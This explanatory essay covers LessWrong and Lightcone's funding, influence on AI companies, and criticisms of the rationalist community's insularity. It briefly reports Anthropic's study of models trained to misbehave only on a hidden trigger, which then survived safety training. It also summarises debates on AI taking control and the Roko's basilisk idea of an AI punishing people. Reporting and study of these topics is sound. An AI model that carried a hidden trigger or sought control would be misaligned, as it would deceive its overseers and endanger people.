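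The best outside evidence comes from Open Philanthropy's surveys of people it thought were doing promising work on AI safety and similar problems. From about 200 responses in 2020, it estimated that LessWrong 2.0 had cost $46 per point of impact, against $88 for the careers charity 80,000 Hours and $273 for CFAR. Of about 350 respondents in 2023, roughly 45 put Yudkowsky's writing among their four most important influences, 40 named the rest of LessWrong, and 125 named 80,000 Hours.

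The surveys support the broader claim that LessWrong and the Forum helped people into the field, though they can't confirm the figures for hours. Eli Rose, who evaluated Lightcone for Open Philanthropy, pointed out that the respondents were people whom the field had already helped, so the surveys would largely miss any harm. The surveys also show that Yudkowsky was still influential more than a decade after he finished the Sequences, as respondents mentioned his writing about as often as everything else on LessWrong combined.

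### Yudkowsky's posts since 2021

Yudkowsky became a regular presence on the site again in late 2021, when MIRI published a long series of debates between him and other alignment researchers. They argued about how suddenly AI might become dangerous and whether earlier systems would give enough warning.

On April Fools' Day 2022, Yudkowsky posted *MIRI announces new "Death With Dignity" strategy*. Despite the date, he largely meant it. He wrote that humanity was very unlikely to survive advanced AI and that people should work to improve the odds anyway, however slightly. He warned against desperate schemes that relied on the world being more convenient than it is.

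He gave his reasons that June in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*. Engineers usually learn from failures, but they could not learn from the first serious failure of an AI capable of killing everyone. Developers therefore have to train it on safe tasks and hope its good behaviour carries over to dangerous ones. He saw little reason to expect that, since training an AI to act a certain way does not guarantee that it wants what its makers want. One careful company can't solve the problem by refusing to build such a system, because another company will build it.

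Paul Christiano, another leading alignment researcher, replied at length two weeks later. He agreed that AI might permanently take control from people but thought Yudkowsky was much too confident. He argued that researchers could learn a great deal from weaker systems, and that those systems might help solve the problem before any of them could take over. Their main disagreement is over whether failures in weaker systems resemble the ones that would matter later.

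### LessWrong and Lightcone today

LessWrong is now much larger than in its first heyday. In 2025 it had 4.2 million users and 22 million page views, or about 60,000 views a day. The old site's best month averaged 32,400 views a day, although the two counts may not be strictly comparable. According to Lightcone Infrastructure, almost twice as many people visited as in previous years. Some came because chatbots recommended the site, which Habryka thinks happens hundreds or thousands of times a day.

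People also used chatbots to help write posts for LessWrong. New submissions more than tripled in 2025, and many broke the site's rules on AI-written text. The team tried automatic detection and rebuilt its moderation page, which cut the time spent on each batch by about 40%. The site also gained new human writing in November 2025, when 41 writers paid to stay in Berkeley and publish something every day. They wrote 212 of the site's 748 posts that month, and their posts averaged 50 karma, compared with 28 for everyone else's.

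They stayed at Lighthaven, a campus of about 30,000 square feet that Lightcone runs for conferences and visiting researchers. Running the campus cost $3.6 million in 2025, including $1 million in mortgage interest, and it earned $3.2 million. Donations covered the $400,000 gap, another $1.7 million for LessWrong and other projects, and $1 million in interest still owed from 2024.

Lightcone needed about $2 million in donations for 2026, and Habryka wrote that he expected to close the organization if he could not raise $1.4 million. By June the donation page, Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser* (2025), showed $1,457,155 raised. Lightcone depended on individual donors because it had lost most of its large funders. The crypto exchange FTX had collapsed, and Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, had stopped considering grants to Lightcone after Good Ventures, Open Philanthropy's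 main backer, withdrew from that kind of work. Lightcone's main remaining institutional funder was the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money for the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn.

Lightcone also helps other people give money away. Donors had already distributed more than $100 million using software it helped develop, through the Survival and Flourishing Fund and a Lightcone grant programme. In *Lightcone Commons* (2026), Habryka announced a new platform that opens this system to more donors. They can follow the advice of paid evaluators, including Yudkowsky. Donors who want to support the same project share its cost in proportion to their budgets. If one donor is giving away $3 million and another $1 million, and both want a project to get $100,000, the first pays $75,000 and the second $25,000. If only the first thinks it should get $150,000, that donor pays the extra $50,000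 alone.

Habryka expected donors to give about $20 million in the first round. Tallinn offered $10 million if others matched it, and Dustin Moskovitz, the co-founder of Good Ventures, planned to give about $5 million. Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy* reports that the first round's grants were settled by November. Lightcone charges a 3% fee, which would be $600,000 on $20 million. Four such rounds a year would bring in $2.4 million, more than the donations it needed for 2026, though the largest donors pay a lower rate and the platform has its own costs.

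### Influence on AI companies

Lightcone Infrastructure also claims that ideas from LessWrong have "clearly" and heavily influenced the leaders of at least four of five large AI companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, DeepMind and xAI). The claim comes from a fundraiser describing its own importance, and the evidence for it varies a lot between companies.

In February 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in human-level AI, had helped DeepMind find funding and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman thought Yudkowsky might have done more than anyone to speed up the technology, though Yudkowsky wanted the opposite. DeepMind's history supports the remark about its funding. Its founders met Peter Thiel, an early investor, through the Singularity Summit, a conference run by Yudkowsky's institute.

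But this is evidence about Yudkowsky more than about LessWrong. DeepMind's founders met Thiel in 2010, when the site was a year old, and OpenAI began in 2015, when LessWrong was in steep decline. Both events came before the site was rebuilt, so the rebuilt site can't be credited with either.

Anthropic's clearest link to the Alignment Forum is through its staff. Hubinger went to work there, and in 2024 he and his colleagues trained models to behave badly only when a certain trigger appeared, then found that standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. The experiment tested a worry he had first described on the Forum. The Forum therefore shaped the company's research, but the experiment is not evidence of what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, took from LessWrong.

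The evidence for xAI is thinner. Its founder, Elon Musk, once planned to make a joke about Roko's basilisk, a notorious LessWrong thought experiment about a future AI that punishes people who did not help create it. But his early warnings about AI cited Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Meta fits the claim worst. Yann LeCun, its chief AI scientist until 2025, argued with Yudkowsky in public and dismissed his fears.

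## The charge of insularity and the replies, 2010 to 2026

Critics have complained since 2010 that LessWrong's members don't test their ideas against other people's, which matters if LessWrong has influenced the companies that build AI. The charge of insularity combines five claims: members defer to Yudkowsky, they ignore outside scholarship, they are too alike, the community produces cult-like groups, and the people who fund, judge and carry out AI safety research know each other too well. The evidence is much better for some of these claims than for others.

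### Deference to Yudkowsky

Critics' favourite example is Roko's basilisk. On 23 July 2010 a LessWrong user called Roko described an otherwise benevolent future superintelligence that would punish anyone who had known it might exist and hadn't helped build it. The punishment couldn't change the past, but people who predicted it might work harder to build the AI. Roko based the argument on Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, in which an agent takes into account that others may have predicted its choice. Since the threat could only work on people who knew about it, reading the post was supposedly dangerous.

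Yudkowsky called Roko an idiot, deleted the post and barred the topic for five years. He did not accept the argument, because the AI would gain nothing by punishing anyone once it existed, and people know far too little about such a machine for it to blackmail them in advance. But Roko had mentioned someone who had nightmares about the idea, and Yudkowsky wanted to spare other users that. He also worried that somebody might find a version that worked. The ban backfired and made the post famous.

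The ban shows how much power Yudkowsky had over the site, but it is poor evidence that users shared his worry. Gwern Branwen, a prominent member, wrote that only a few users took the basilisk very seriously.

Yudkowsky had written about the dangers of deference before LessWrong existed. In his 2007 essay "Every Cause Wants to Be a Cult", he argued that groups drift towards cultishness by default, however good their cause, and that members have to keep working against it. "Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs" describes one way this happens. When events embarrass a group, the doubters leave first. Those who stay are more extreme on average and have fewer doubters to restrain them, which gives the next moderate member a reason to leave. He therefore thought groups should lean towards tolerating dissent.

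People can write such warnings and still ignore them, so the reception of Holden Karnofsky's critique is better evidence. Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued on LessWrong in May 2012 that people should not donate to Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute. He thought the institute had overlooked "tool" AI, which, like a route planner, would calculate and display the best option but leave the decision to a person. He also wrote that the institute had few impressive achievements or endorsements and no good way of finding out if it was wrong. LessWrong featured the post prominently, and users' votes made it one of the highest-scoring in the site's history.

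LessWrong users who simply deferred to Yudkowsky would not have rewarded Karnofsky's attack on his institute. Christiano's long rebuttal in 2022 also found a large audience on the site. It is harder to rule out that users defer to Yudkowsky about which questions matter, because Karnofsky and Christiano were both disputing his answers to questions he had put on the agenda.

### Outside scholarship

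Some of the complaints about scholarship came from inside the community. In 2011 Luke Muehlhauser told LessWrong's users that much of Yudkowsky's philosophy resembled the work of W. V. Quine, a leading 20th-century American philosopher, and urged them to read more of the existing academic work.

In 2018 the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz described refereeing a paper by Yudkowsky and Soares for a philosophy journal, which rejected it. The paper was on functional decision theory, a successor to timeless decision theory. Schwarz thought it made a significant point but fell short in clarity, argument and treatment of the existing literature. But in 2020 the *Journal of Philosophy*, one of the discipline's most respected journals, published a paper on the theory by Soares and Ben Levinstein, an academic philosopher.

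According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, researchers who worried about existential risk built their own intellectual world outside the universities, which freed them from academia's baggage but perhaps also deprived them of some of its strengths. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied that world in 2024, including its forums, forecasting sites and prize competitions. As *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises their findings, its members rely heavily on trust and reputation, and their close networks and shared jargon risk making everyone think alike.

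Two recent studies measured the separation between AI safety and the field closest to it, AI ethics, whose researchers mostly study harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 about safety or ethics. They then looked at who had written papers together and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field.

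That figure needs a baseline, which their other results make it possible to estimate. They report that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations and 68.2% of ethics researchers' were with their own side. So for every 100 collaborations between two safety researchers there were about 36 across the divide and 77 between two ethics researchers:

(100 + 77) / (100 + 77 + 36) ≈ 0.83

If the same people had paired up at random, about half of their collaborations would have stayed within one field, so the divide is real and large. But the three percentages are consistent only if every author is classed as either safety or ethics, whereas Roytburg and Miller classify 51% of authors with two or more papers as mixed, a group the headline figure does not show.

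Some of their other results are less dramatic when compared with random labels. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths between the two fields, but the figure is still 52.9% when the labels "safety" and "ethics" are shuffled at random, so it is weak evidence that the connection between the fields is fragile. Within five steps, 16.9% of safety-ethics pairs can reach each other, compared with 21.5% under random labels.

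Unlike references, co-authorship also can't show who is avoiding whom, since a joint paper needs both sides. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) examined 3,555 papers, including preprints from safety labs, and had a language model judge how each one treated the other field.

| | AI safety | AI ethics |
|---|---|---|
| Collaborations within the field (Roytburg and Miller) | 73.5% | 68.2% |
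| Papers that never refer to the other field (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh) | 60% | 75% |
| Papers that reject the other field's approach outright | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| Papers that seriously try to combine the two | 2.1% | 1.2% |

AI safety researchers often ignore AI ethics, and ethics researchers ignore safety even more often. Most references in either direction are superficial, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh class 95.4% of all the papers they examined as disengaged from the other field.

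Both studies measure the academic field that LessWrong helped start, not posts on the forum. They support the claim that AI safety is separate from AI ethics, but they don't test whether LessWrong's users ignore economics, psychology or philosophy. The field has changed in response to its critics. According to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), it has broadened to include governance and the wider systems in which people use AI.

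### Who the members are

LessWrong's own surveys largely confirm that its members are alike. In Alexander's *2011 Survey Results*, 89% of 1,090 respondents were male. In 2023, 75% of 558 respondents were men who are not transgender, and in 2024 the share was 81% of the 273 who answered the question. Samples this small can differ by up to about six points by chance, so the last two surveys don't show that the share of men went back up.

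The 2024 respondents had a median age of 31. About 78% were white and not Hispanic, 78% were atheists, and 58% worked or studied in computing or AI. Their politics varied more: 36% called themselves liberals, 28% libertarians, 18% social democrats and 5% conservatives. Because the survey was voluntary and only 279 people took part in 2024, down from 3,083 in 2016, it probably describes committed members better than the site's millions of visitors.

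Similar people may overlook the same things. *Whose Safety?* (2026) reports that none of 2,182 AI safety papers named Black people or communities of the African diaspora. Many of those papers deal with technical properties of models and had no reason to name any group, though this explains a low count better than a count of zero. The finding concerns AI safety research, whose authors may differ from LessWrong's users.

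The same worry came up about LessWrong's design when the site was rebuilt in 2017. One user objected that the team was building it for existing rationalists instead of first interviewing the outsiders it wanted to attract, such as psychologists, political advisers and national security staff. Habryka replied that online forums fail much more often by being dull than by being strange, and that many of LessWrong's oddities came from careful thought about how to hold a discussion. The user answered that there were two communities, one of people who wanted to improve reasoning and another of friends with the same hobbies and jokes, and that the site might select for the second. Habryka's reply explains why a forum needs a character of its own, but it doesn't answer this objection. The site's later growth suggests that the design didn't keep readers away, but it is little evidence of who felt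 welcome to write.

Critics also associate the community with neoreaction, a movement that rejects democracy and wants a monarch or chief executive to run the state. The connection has some basis. Michael Anissimov, once the Singularity Institute's media director, became a prominent neoreactionary, and others argued for the movement's ideas in LessWrong's comments. But in the 2016 survey, only 28 of 3,060 respondents (0.9%) identified as neoreactionaries. Yudkowsky publicly rejected the movement in 2013, writing that LessWrong was explicitly pro-Enlightenment and that he had never agreed to let neoreactionaries cite him as a supporter.

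These numbers show that neoreaction is not common among members, but they don't rebut the charge Gideon Lewis-Kraus made in *The New Yorker* in 2020, that rationalists had given "safe harbor" to egregious ideas, including scientific racism, by being so willing to debate them. Many rationalists would accept the description and defend the practice, because they think it is better to refute a vile idea than to make it forbidden knowledge. The ban on discussing the basilisk does not fit well with that defence.

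### Cult-like groups

In October 2021 Zoe Curzi published an account of her time at Leverage Research, a Bay Area organisation that studied psychology and hoped to change the world with what it learned. Its social circle overlapped with the rationalists'. Curzi wrote that members examined one another's minds in long sessions, often with people who had power over their careers. She said the group became paranoid and left her with lasting psychological harm. Another former member published a long, more sympathetic account that December. Leverage had already disbanded the group in 2019 and continued as a smaller organisation.

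Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, responded to Curzi's post with an account of the circle around MIRI and CFAR. She alleged that secrecy about research and constant talk of imminent catastrophe had contributed to several people's mental health crises, including her own. Others who had been there disputed the comparison with Leverage, and some blamed the crises on a smaller group outside both organisations. All of these accounts are personal testimony, and no independent investigation has settled which is right.

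The Zizians are a far more serious case. They formed in the Bay Area around a blogger known as Ziz LaSota, who combined ideas from LessWrong with radical veganism and anarchism. They came to regard MIRI and CFAR as corrupt. They protested at a CFAR event in 2019, and organisers banned them from community events.

Authorities have linked people associated with the group to four killings: those of a couple in Pennsylvania at the end of 2022, and those of a landlord in California and a US Border Patrol agent in Vermont in January 2025. Some writers count six deaths by including two of the group's associates, one whom the landlord shot during an earlier attack on him and one who died in the shootout with the agent. By late 2025, prosecutors had charged one person with murdering the landlord and another with murdering the agent, and were seeking the death penalty in the agent's case. Neither case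 had come to trial. Nobody faced a murder charge over the couple. LaSota faced weapons and other charges, but none for the killings.

Ozy Brennan, a rationalist writer, asked in *Asterisk* magazine in 2025 why the community had produced several such groups. Brennan's explanation starts with the Sequences, which seem to promise that readers can learn to think far better than other people and help save the world. When this doesn't happen, newcomers may follow someone who claims to have the missing technique. Rationalists also take arguments seriously enough to act on strange conclusions. The danger grows when members live and work together, spend their days analysing one another's minds and lose touch with outsiders who might tell them they have gone wrong. Groups with practical work do better, because members can see from the work when they are mistaken.

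Greg Epstein, a humanist chaplain at Harvard, went further in *The New York Times* the same year. He pointed to the billions of dollars at stake and the effect of the group's "eccentric vision" on people's lives, and said it would not take much more to make the whole community a cult.

Brennan explains the facts better. Money and an unusual vision also describe many political movements and start-ups, while the groups that did harm shared isolation and control over members' lives. Most rationalists live under neither, and people leave the community and criticise it freely. But Brennan's account doesn't clear the wider community, which supplied the promise and the sense of emergency. Anna Salamon of CFAR made a similar point about the Zizians when she said that believing AI will bring either utopia or death is already partway to the dynamics of a doomsday cult.

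### Funders, judges and researchers

Karnofsky's later career shows how closely funding and research overlap. After criticising Yudkowsky's institute as an outsider, he helped found Open Philanthropy. In 2017 it gave OpenAI $30 million. It disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, advised the foundation and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The Amodeis later co-founded Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn led its first large funding round, and Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune paid for Open Philanthropy's grants, also invested. Karnofsky joined Anthropic in January 2025.

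Open Philanthropy's grants to MIRI show why this matters for judging research. In 2016 it gave $500,000 despite strong reservations about MIRI's work. In 2017 it gave $3.75 million, partly because an unnamed outside machine-learning researcher had written a very favourable review of one MIRI paper. As part of its evidence for the reviewer's credentials, it reported that a close adviser thought highly of the reviewer. Although the first grant shows that the foundation was willing to disappoint people it knew, the second relied on its trust in the adviser and the adviser's trust in the reviewer, which an outsider couldn't check.

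Defenders can reply that few people were qualified to judge AI safety research in those years, and most of them inevitably knew each other. The foundation was also open about the conflicts of interest, and Good Ventures later stopped funding Lightcone, which shows that friendship did not guarantee money. These replies are fair, but disclosing a conflict does not make the person judging independent. Of the five claims, this one has the strongest evidence.

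This does not show that the people involved are running a campaign together. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, who has his own political fund for AI, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Even Duncan's (2026) hostile essay, *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, describes the people involved as a social scene and "not a secret society coordinating over dinner".

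### The dispute over Jacob Coxon

The argument intensified again on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years as a researcher there and at OpenAI. He wrote on X that the two companies were "gambling with our lives", and the post had more than 115 million views by the next day. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* reports that scientists at OpenAI also backed Coxon, while a Pentagon official dismissed the warning as a "doom loop".

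Some people suspected a stunt to make Anthropic's technology look powerful. Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left before any of his shares vested and had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. He gave up the shares two months before they would have vested, which is a good answer to the suspicion.

Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, alleges that Coxon was a committed believer before he joined either company and that an organised network helped him time and publicise his exit. Ben Goertzel builds AI himself and was once research director at Yudkowsky's institute, so he knows the community but is hardly neutral. Josh Marshall, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, notes in Talking Points Memo's *We Need to Talk about AI, the 'Rationalists' and 'Longtermism'* that Coxon spent formative years among London's rationalists. That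 makes prior belief plausible, but it is not evidence of coordination. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, points out that people had given much the same warning before, and that many of those warnings drew far less attention.

Marshall finds the community's ideas absurd and is troubled that so many of the people warning about AI belong to it, but he says this doesn't make AI safe. Their membership does affect how strongly their agreement counts as evidence. Suppose an expert is three times as likely to warn of a danger if it is real as if it isn't. Warnings from ten experts who had studied the evidence independently would multiply the odds that it is real by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, but warnings from ten who had accepted the same argument from the same essays would multiply them by little more than three.

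Hubinger became known through the Alignment Forum, so his agreement with Coxon about the danger is weaker evidence than his position suggests. The agreement of Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who signed a public warning about extinction in 2023, is stronger evidence because they came to the subject from decades of academic work on neural networks. But Hubinger's statement that Anthropic had no plan yet doesn't depend on what he learned from LessWrong. He was in a position to know, and Anthropic had good reason to prefer that he not say it.
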